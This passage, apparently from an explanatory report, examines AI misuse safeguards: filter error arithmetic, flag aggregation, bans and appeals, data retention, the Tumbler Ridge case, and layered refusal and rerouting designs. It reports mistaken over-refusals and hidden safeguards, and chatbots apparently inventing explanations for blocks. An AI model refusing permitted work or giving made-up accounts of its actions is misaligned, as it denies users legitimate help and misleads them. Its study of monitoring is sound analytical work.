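Marking can reduce deception, but it would not have helped the women whose photographs Grok's users altered, because a sexualised image violates the person in it even if it has a perfect watermark. The EU addresses that harm through a separate ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

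## Errors and costs at scale

Filters, monitoring and source checks all make mistakes, and a large service runs them millions of times. When misuse is rare, even an accurate control flags far more innocent exchanges than harmful ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

Take a service that handles 100 million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, and a filter with a recall of 95%. These volumes are illustrative. The filter flags 950 of the harmful exchanges, but it also checks 99,999,000 harmless ones, so the false positive rate determines how many flags are wrong:

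| False positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 950 | about 380,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |

The first two rates match figures that Anthropic reported for its 2025 and 2026 weapons filters. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter correctly passes about 99,950 of every 100,000 harmless exchanges, but about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. The rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the flags to be right.

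Catching all 1,000 harmful exchanges at the same 0.05% false positive rate would raise the filter's precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. The frequency of misuse affects precision much more. If 100,000 of the exchanges were harmful, the original filter would have a precision of about 66%. A company can therefore rely more on a flag for a common problem, such as spam, than on one for a rare problem, such as weapons, even if both filters have the same error rates.

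A false flag does little harm if it only sends the exchange to a second classifier. It does more harm if the company refuses the request, adds the flag to the user's record or asks an employee to read the conversation.

### The work of reviewing flags

If an employee needed five minutes for each flag, the filter with the 0.05% rate would create about 4,250 hours of work, and the one with the 0.38% rate about 31,700 hours.

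A second automated check can reduce this. For example, a language model might clear 98% of the false flags and keep 90% of the correct ones. At the 0.05% rate, reviewers would then receive 855 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half would be real misuse. Reviewing them would take about 155 hours. But the company would miss 145 harmful exchanges instead of 50. The time saved also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both tend to flag harmless questions, such as a vet's questions about poisons, the second will pass many of the first one's false flags on to the reviewers.

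Companies often reserve human review for decisions with serious consequences. In its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. Trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to someone losing an account, and a person read each appeal. Staff also reviewed images that a classifier had flagged as possible child sexual abuse before OpenAI reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

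OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the centre in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Any images that staff examined and cleared would add to their workload but not to this total. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports in the same period. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. New images usually need more judgement because no one has yet confirmed what they show.

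### Adding up flags on one account

Several flags on the same account can be much stronger evidence of misuse than one. Suppose a service has one misuser for every 10,000 honest users. If 40% of a misuser's requests trigger a flag, compared with 2% of an honest user's, a misuser's request is 20 times as likely to trigger one.

If the flags are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 20. Independence here means that among honest users, one flag does not make another more likely, and the same is true among misusers. After *n* flags on *n* requests, the odds are

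odds = (1 / 10,000) × 20^*n*

Three flags give odds of 8,000 to 10,000, or 0.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 44%. A fourth raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the probability to about 94%. One flag gives a probability of 0.2%, so four weak flags seem to justify a ban that one would not.

### When one innocent reason explains every flag

The calculation fails for a security tester whose job involves attack code, because her requests repeatedly trigger the filter for the same innocent reason. The first flag may show that she works with such code, but later flags add almost no information.

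To see how much this matters, imagine 100 misusers and a million honest users, 1,000 of whom are testers whose requests always trigger the filter. The other honest users still trigger it 2% of the time. The testers raise the average for honest users only to 2.1%, so a company that looked at the average would notice little difference. But they transform the result for people with several flags:

| Requests, all flagged | Probability of misuse if flags are independent | Probability with 1,000 testers among the users |
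|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 44% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.3% |

After four requests, the company would expect all 1,000 testers to have four flags, but only two or three of the misusers to have that many. If it banned everyone with four flags, nearly all the bans would be wrongful. The probability that a flagged user is a misuser falls after the second flag, because misusers are flagged less consistently than these testers, whose every request is flagged.

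Using several classifiers may not solve the problem. In its list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block, Anthropic acknowledges that a valid penetration test can include breaking into a system, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network and developing an exploit, so one authorised job could produce four flags with different names.

Users can also generate more flags by retrying a message that was flagged by mistake. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a ChatGPT user who complained about having to redo a message many times to find the words that triggered the filter. If each attempt counts separately, one misunderstood word can look like a determined effort to break the rules.

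A company can reduce this error by counting flags that probably share a cause as one piece of evidence, and by looking for evidence that the innocent explanation would not produce. For example, a job in security explains requests for exploits, but not a stolen payment card. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company's systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and its *Cyber Safety* adds that even activity unrelated to cybersecurity may trigger a flag. *Cyber Safety* also invites people who do high-risk security work to verify their identity, which gives the company new information about the user instead of another score for the same kind of request.

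### What each mistake costs

A blocked answer is usually the smallest loss, especially if a weaker model answers instead. But the loss depends on how closely a person's work resembles what the filter blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 22.0% overall when tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 were included.

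Mistaken blocks can also lose a company customers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic has since reduced the interventions, but it kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and acknowledged that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The reductions it has announced, such as 85% fewer biology interventions, do not by themselves give an error rate, because an 85% reduction could be a fall from 20% of requests to 3% or from 2% to 0.3%.

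Hidden safeguards are worse for honest users than visible ones. A user who does not know that a safeguard has changed an answer cannot report the mistake, and may waste time looking for a fault in their own work. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards that restricted work on developing advanced language models. Anthropic apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible.

Losing an account does more damage because it also blocks every harmless use. In November 2026, Google disabled the programmer Noah Dunnagan's account after wrongly concluding that a bot had created it or used it alongside other accounts. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that Google restored the account after his complaint spread on X. Few people can count on recovering an account that way. Google said that its systems had reacted to signs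 of a possible hijacking or other abuse, and that the ban was unrelated to its AI products. It is now extending text-message checks so that more people can recover an account without contacting support.

The damage from a ban also depends on what the user can still access. Google may delete an account that has been disabled for a year, and some users on X said that files and emails were missing when they got their accounts back. People can still log in to export their data after Anthropic bans their individual Claude accounts for breaking its usage policy, but they may need to find another service for new work.

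When a company misses an operation, most of the harm falls on people outside the service. The customers of the fake dating apps could not appeal Anthropic's failure to notice the studio sooner. The harm could be far greater if the company missed someone developing a biological weapon.

These differences justify different thresholds. If wrongly banning an honest user does four times as much harm as leaving a misuser active, a ban is worthwhile only when the probability of misuse is above 80%, which takes four flags in the example with independent flags. A request for more information might do an honest user only a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent if sent to a misuser, so it would be worthwhile above about 2%, or after two flags. But a company that wrongly treats the flags as independent will choose the wrong response even if it has set both thresholds sensibly.

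### What users report about refusals

Gao and colleagues examined the moderation policies of 14 AI tools for generating text and images. They also collected 1,123 Reddit posts about experiences of moderation in creative work, and analysed a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments. The posts covered six tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney.

Users shared examples of all six tools blocking malicious requests, and some were grateful. But they also described mistaken blocks on five of the six. One user said an image tool rejected the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait, apparently because of its violent meaning. On all six tools, users felt that moderation ignored the context of creative work, for example by treating a fight in a fantasy story as harmful violence.

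Users of five tools also complained about unclear explanations. One user asked ChatGPT why their pencil sketch of foxes had been blocked, and it replied that it did not know. Other users got explanations that the chatbot had apparently invented, since the model may not have access to the filter's reason. One person became so wary of unexplained warnings that they stopped using the image tool.

The study shows what kinds of mistake people encountered, but not how often. A count of five tools out of six means that complaints appeared in discussions of five tools, and the mistakes could have affected one request in ten or one in a million. Annoyed people also have more reason to post. The researchers collected the posts in October 2024, so the findings do not describe current models' filters.

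Only five of the 14 tools had a clearly described way to appeal outside the courts, and most of these appeal processes covered account restrictions, not blocked requests or removed outputs. One user reported waiting five months to recover an OpenAI account after a ban related to image generation.

### How many bans companies reverse

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the January and July 2026 editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*:

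| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the change on its page. It may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them.

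The 10.6% is not the error rate of Anthropic's misuse detectors. The totals also include bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, which may explain the bans of people with Russian passports in Meduza's report. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Many of the others may have been spammers who opened new accounts, while some honest users may not have known how to appeal or thought it worth the trouble.

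If the only wrongful bans were the 42,000 that Anthropic overturned, the error rate was about 0.4%. If wrongful bans were as common among people who did not appeal as among those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The number could be even higher, since Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

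The appeals also create a lot of work. The 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 come to about 2,200 a day, compared with about 280 a day in the previous six months. If each one took ten minutes, a day's appeals would take about 370 hours. Anthropic's page does not include the time each appeal takes or the number of people who review them.

OpenAI records warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so its suspension total can include users who kept their accounts. If it takes several actions over one piece of content, it counts each action. OpenAI's 2024 report described how staff check their decisions but did not give an error rate for account bans.

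Social networks and online shops reverse far more of the decisions that users challenge. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. These decisions mostly concerned posts, products and accounts, so they do not show what the rate should be for an AI service.

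Reversal rates also vary too much to be a simple measure of error. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analysed platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it decided, TikTok in 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. A platform can have a high rate because it makes many mistakes, because it corrects them readily, or because only people with strong cases appeal. It can also have a low rate because it rejects good appeals.

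Independent review helps only if the reviewer can examine the evidence. The Appeals Centre settles disputes between users and social platforms in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms could not or would not provide the content the Centre needed. An AI company would have to solve the same problem, and the evidence for a ban might include months of private conversations.

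### Comparing the costs

The main costs of the three controls fall in different places:

| Cost | Output filter | Usage monitoring | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | About 1% of the cost of running the model in Anthropic's January 2026 design | About $49 per 100,000 conversations for Clio | Mostly a single check, not one for every request |
| Delay | Usually a fraction of a second | None for the user if it runs afterwards | Minutes for an ID check, weeks for some professional access |
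| Human review | Testing the filter and examining complaints | Investigating accounts and deciding appeals | Reading applications and resolving failed checks |
| Outside fees | None if the company builds its own | None if the company builds its own | Possible charge for each check |
| User effort | Rewording blocked requests | Appealing against bans | Providing documents, buying a security key or applying again |

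Filtering costs grow with the number of exchanges, and human review costs with the number of flags. Computing can cost less than review. At the price Anthropic reported for Clio, which groups conversations, analysing 100 million conversations would cost $49,000. Reviewing the roughly 51,000 flags from the 0.05% filter would cost about $127,000 at $30 an hour. Clio could not replace those reviewers, because it is poor at finding isolated cases of misuse, but it could help them decide which groups of accounts to examine first.

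Developing the controls also takes skilled staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. It later began setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Its announcement does not give the number of people or the cost.

The time and money that identity checks take depend mainly on how many people have to pass them. If 10 million users each spent five minutes on a check, the total would be about 830,000 hours, nearly all of it honest people's time. Anthropic does not list its verification fees on its transparency page, so readers cannot use the page to compare them with the cost of computing or review. A company can limit the fees and the time by checking only people who want riskier capabilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for cybersecurity.

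Lacking a suitable check can also cut off permitted users. When the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed to use them. Most users did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

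## Privacy and the use of stored conversations

If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in June 2026, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, but it would also have held a record of every user's nationality. To treat users differently, a company usually has to know more about them, including the majority who have done nothing wrong.

An output filter needs the least information because it can score a request and a reply, deliver or block the reply, and then delete both. Usage monitoring needs a history linked to an account, which can reveal far more than any single message in it. For example, a colleague who saw a question about a rash, a question about divorce law and a draft resignation letter in the same history might be able to identify the writer.

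An identity check creates a record of a person's ID document and often their face, which they cannot change after a leak as they could a password. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, which holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic does not copy the images, but its staff can view them through Persona's platform, for example to decide an appeal. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the records, but its help page does not give the period. Anthropic says it does not train models on the records and discloses them to others only when valid legal process requires it.

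### How long companies keep conversations

At the end of 2025, the companies' main default periods were:

| Company | Consumer service | Business service |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days for API logs |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Usually up to 30 days for API requests and replies |
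| Google | 18 months; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | Up to 30 days for prompts logged after a suspicion |
| Microsoft | 18 months | Up to 30 days for prompts held for possible human review |

Exceptions to the default retention periods can matter more than the defaults. OpenAI could keep deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons. If Anthropic flagged a conversation as a violation, it could keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Deleting a chat therefore offered the least protection to people a company suspected, including those it suspected by mistake.

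Companies also change these terms. Google's 30-day limit comes from Google Cloud's September 2025 policy, under which the company stored logged prompts in the region the customer had chosen. Google later began logging, by default, all prompts sent to the most capable models from other companies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires, but it sets no specific number of days. Preventing abuse can be a legitimate purpose, but a company has to weigh it against users' interests, so it would struggle to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case one proved useful. Stricter rules apply when a company uses facial data to identify someone. It then needs the person's explicit consent or one of a few other legal grounds.

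### Who can read a conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how staff read ChatGPT conversations. After an automated system flags an account or conversation, trained reviewers examine the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. They work in secure systems, have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential. These rules restrict who reads a conversation, but a reviewer who needs context may still read a lot of it.

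Microsoft employees who review stored conversations on its Azure cloud must use specially secured computers and get a manager's approval when they need access. The reviewers are located in the European Economic Area if the customer's Azure resource is there. Under Google Cloud's 2025 policy, authorised employees could assess flagged prompts, but customers who paid by invoice were exempt from prompt logging and others could ask to opt out.

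People who use a chatbot through their employer may therefore have more privacy from the AI company than people who use it at home, although the employer may be able to read their chats. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI's business plans cover more than nine million users. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an AI expert familiar with its safety operations called such plans "a total blind spot" in many cases. A threat-assessment specialist told the magazine that most of the half-dozen recent chatbot cases he had seen involved possible violence at corporate workplaces.

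### The conflict with zero data retention

Security firms have a good reason to want zero data retention, because a penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that the client has not yet fixed. Anyone who stole the logs could use those flaws to break into the client's systems.

The same logs could also show that an approved tester was attacking someone without permission. Anthropic therefore requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention. However, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic still requires retention for any defensive product they build on the programme's models for outside customers.

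Anthropic also plans an option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic would then hold fewer conversations. How well the option preserves evidence will depend on whether customers can delete or withhold records when Anthropic wants to investigate.

Some monitoring is still possible with zero data retention. A filter can check each exchange as it happens, and a provider could keep a count of an account's flags without the text. But a reviewer who saw four flags and no conversations could not tell whether they came from an attack or from one authorised test. Investigators also could not search the internet for the account's outputs, the way OpenAI did with the tweets it traced from Rybar.

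### Monitoring through another company's cloud

When a customer uses a model through a cloud provider, the company that built the model may not have the logs. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft runs the abuse monitoring and its employees do the human review. If a fraud ring used both Azure and OpenAI's own service, each company would have part of the record.

Anthropic tries to close this gap for members of its cyber programme through the terms of access. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform must accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

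Amazon's Bedrock cloud lacks the human review that Anthropic normally requires, so for now the only Bedrock customers who can join are those that have negotiated a retention exemption. Other security firms cannot join through Bedrock, even if they are willing to let Anthropic store and read their conversations. Anthropic says it is working to include more Bedrock customers.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

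On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In June 2025, a user described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that, according to one lawsuit, the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police.

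OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also cited privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

After she was banned from ChatGPT, she opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

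By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring cases to police. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement some months earlier, and that a case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds. In April 2026, its published standard was still an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the company applied it with this added flexibility.

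Nobody knows whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. According to Mother Jones, police had gone to the home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had once confiscated guns there and later returned them, though those guns were not used in the attack. A report might have given police evidence they lacked, or it might have been another warning that led to nothing.

### From a company's logs to a public court record

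The case also shows that a company can disclose stored conversations long after it has closed an account. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to police. A company could do this only if it had kept the messages. Under a strict 30-day limit, the June 2025 conversations would have been deleted long before the shooting.

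British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the government. On 3 December, a US judge ordered the chat logs released on 8 December with only narrow redactions, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Conversations about weapons and explosives will be withheld while the parties propose how to seal them.

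OpenAI had based its argument for secrecy partly on British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She also noted that no person or organisation in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. Her decision concerns one person's logs in an unusually public case, so it does not mean that other users' chats will become public, but a company's promises of confidentiality cannot bind a court.

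Governments also request data directly. Under its policy for these requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Requests have increased:

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account information without conversations | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations or other content | 75 | 146 |
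| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the 10 emergency requests. OpenAI's transparency page does not include the number of times the company contacted police on its own initiative about violent threats, so readers cannot use it to judge the effect of the looser criteria.

### The case for a duty to report

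After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report, according to Fortune (2026). With a common threshold, the decision to report would no longer depend on each company's policy or its fear of bad publicity.

Supporters can also point out that the AI company may be the only one to see a warning. Friends and strangers can report a threatening post on a social network, but usually only the user and the company can read a chat. But the company knows little about the user's life. Police or a trained threat-assessment team could combine the chat with other evidence, such as a history of violence, access to guns or a worried call from a teacher. They might then recognise that someone who seemed only mildly alarming to each organisation is dangerous.

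A ban without a report can make this problem worse, because the company loses sight of the person, who can move to another chatbot or open a new account. One Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the June 2025 ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

Federal law already requires AI companies in the United States to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they discover, though it does not require them to search for it. But a match with a known abuse image is much stronger evidence of a crime than a violent story in a chat.

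The duty of therapists may be a closer parallel. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. British Columbia is suing under California law, but Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask further questions, while a reviewer at an AI company may have only text that could be from a draft of a novel.

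### The case against

The most immediate objection is the number of false reports. Suppose that 800 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users are planning serious violence, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 720 dangerous users and about 800,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless users and passed on 90% of the dangerous ones, police would receive about 650 correct reports and 8,000 wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even good reviewers could send police to a dozen harmless people for each dangerous one.

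A false report can cause lasting harm. Police may search a home, question a family or use force against someone in a mental health crisis. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have often failed to respond properly to reports. He still thinks companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

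A reporting duty could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with frightening thoughts that they don't want to act on may stop describing them to a chatbot if they expect a police visit. The chatbot could then no longer direct them to a doctor or a crisis line. In August 2025, OpenAI gave a related reason for not referring self-harm cases to police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. It is uncertain how many people would avoid help, and some might talk to a person instead.

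Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, argues that a chat resembles a private message or a web search, because only the user and the provider can normally see it. Canada's earlier online harms bill, which lapsed in 2025, exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child abuse material, did not require companies to search for harmful content. Geist also argues that a company that must report dangerous chats has to analyse private ones to find them, and has an incentive to report too many to protect itself.

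This argument is stronger against a duty to search for threats than against a duty to report threats that staff have already found. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and discussed calling the police, so a reporting duty would have required no new surveillance. But a duty limited to what staff know would give a company a reason to review fewer flagged conversations, or to sell more plans under which it stores nothing.

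Canada's current proposal, Bill C-34, focuses more on disclosure. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) says chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour and have emergency measures for crises. Fines could reach 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. According to McCarthy Tétrault, operators would also have to describe any procedures for reporting serious risks to police and disclose how often they use them. In March, three months before the government introduced the bill, Geist proposed a law centred on this kind of transparency. A House of Commons committee was still examining the bill on 5 December, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

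### Summaries and automated review

Companies can reduce the number of conversations that people read. Anthropic's Clio describes groups of conversations instead. Leaving out small groups protects privacy, but it would also hide a single person planning an attack. Anthropic relaxes these protections when it searches for misuse, which improves detection but gives up much of the privacy.

Microsoft's automated review on Azure also reduces the amount of text that human reviewers read, and the abuse monitoring system does not store the requests and replies that the language model checks. Customers who opt out of human review altogether lose some accuracy, because a human reader would help most in ambiguous cases, such as a violent story that may be a plan.

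The EU's GDPR generally bars companies from relying on software alone for decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it permits such decisions, the affected person can usually ask for a human to review them. If losing an account counts as a serious effect, a company that has deleted the user's conversations will have little evidence for the reviewer to examine.

### Processing inside protected hardware

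A company can also run the model on servers designed to prevent even its own staff from reading the requests. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains a signed measurement of the server's software. The device compares this with a public list of approved versions and encrypts the request so that only a server running one of them can read it. The server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes both.

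Apple has used a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for some of its AI features since 2024, and Google announced a similar one, Private AI Compute, in 2025. A filter can run inside the protected server and block a harmful reply. But if the server keeps nothing, the company cannot connect the parts of a split request or investigate a tip weeks later.

A protected server could in principle store only a running total of suspicion for each account, like the one in *SafeDream*, and alert the company when the total reached a limit. Staff would learn that an account had reached 8.07, for example, but not whether the owner was a criminal or a security tester. They would need the text of the conversations to find out, and a user who wanted to appeal would need it too.

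### Proving eligibility without giving a name

A user can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they qualify for a service without revealing who they are. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple version, a person proves that they know a secret number without disclosing it.

Suppose the secret is 7. The user publishes a code, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 23, which is 13. To prove that they know the secret:

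1. The user picks a random number, 3, and sends 2^3 = 8.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The user computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 9. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.)
4. The service checks that 2^9 and 8 × 13^4 leave the same remainder after dividing by 23. Both leave 6.

The service never receives the 7 and cannot work it out from the 9 without the random 3. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

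Services could still recognise the user by the published code, 13. Anonymous credentials hide the code too. A government or professional body signs a credential that contains the user's secret and facts such as their age or qualifications. The user then proves that they hold a validly signed credential with the required fact, without showing the signature or the other details. Google began adding this kind of proof of age to its Wallet app in 2025. A security association could issue a similar credential to certified testers, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted access programmes ask applicants to identify themselves.

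With full anonymity, a company could not tell whether forty accounts belonged to forty testers or to one person reusing a credential, and a banned user could return immediately. One solution is to derive a code from the user's secret and the name of the service. The code stays the same each time that person uses the service, so the company can limit them to one account and enforce a ban. Other services receive different codes, so they cannot combine their records to track an honest user, but they also cannot recognise someone whom another company has banned. If staff found a credible plan for an attack, they could not use the code to identify the user to the police.

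## How platforms combine the controls

A company that can recognise a returning user, even without knowing their name, can adjust its other controls based on that user's history. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, so the result of a request may depend on a filter, the account's record and an earlier identity check.

### How one control changes another

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to work with two refusal boundaries. Under the standard boundary, the model helps with many dual-use cybersecurity requests, and under the stricter one it refuses most of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company applies the stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. Its monitoring systems also examine more context for these users.

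An account's history changes the chance that a request is harmful. If helping a criminal does 50 times as much harm as refusing an honest user, refusing is worthwhile when more than about 1 in 51 of the people who ask mean harm. So if the figure is 1 in 1,000 among ordinary users and 1 in 20 among users with a record of suspicious requests, the model should help the first group and refuse the second.

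However, a security tester whom the company wrongly rates as higher risk will get more refusals, and the rating will keep rising if the system counts each refused request as new evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool". It may prompt the user of a risky account to apply for trusted access, which gives an honest tester a way to correct the rating.

A company can also send a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In early 2026, when classifiers detected suspicious cybersecurity activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent the traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected accounts could regain the stronger model through trusted access. The company planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on individual requests, so that a programmer's unrelated work would not be sent to the weaker model.

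Anthropic's rerouting depends on the model and the subject:

| Model | Type of request | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Exploits, malware and much dual-use biology | Sends it to an Opus model |
| Opus 5 and 5.5 | Exploits and penetration testing | Sends it to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Dual-use biology | Sends it to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Dual-use biology | Applies safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, without switching models |
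| Opus 5 and 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocks it |

Opus 5 can handle biology requests rerouted from stronger models because it is worse at the long research tasks that could create significant risk. It still has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Anthropic tells the user about the switch, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Rerouting protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. It would not hinder a romance scammer, because an older model can also write warm replies.

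To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier. Someone who tries thousands of phrasings pays for the failures. An honest user also pays for a mistaken block, though Anthropic chose to charge in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

Platforms can loosen filters for users whose identity they have checked. OpenAI tested Astra on writing code to prove that a software flaw is exploitable. The model completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard safeguards and 92% under those of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for defensive work. Under the Daybreak Blue safeguards, it still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cybersecurity requests. In November, ordinary Blue members did not yet have these looser safeguards on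 Astra.

Investigators can help improve the filters. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor partly on conversations from its investigations team, and it bases some of its models' training tasks on records of real cybersecurity sessions. But investigators cannot supply examples from operations that nobody has found, so a filter can miss the same kinds of misuse that monitoring misses. The company also has to keep some cases out of training, because a filter tested on its own training examples will look better than it is.

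### Three requests through one system

Imagine a service that combines features of OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs. It looks up the account's risk level and any approvals, runs the model with the matching refusal boundary, filters the reply and keeps a log. Three users with no suspicious history send it different requests:

| Step | Instructions for a biological weapon | An exploit for a security test | 200 political comments in different voices |
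|---|---|---|---|
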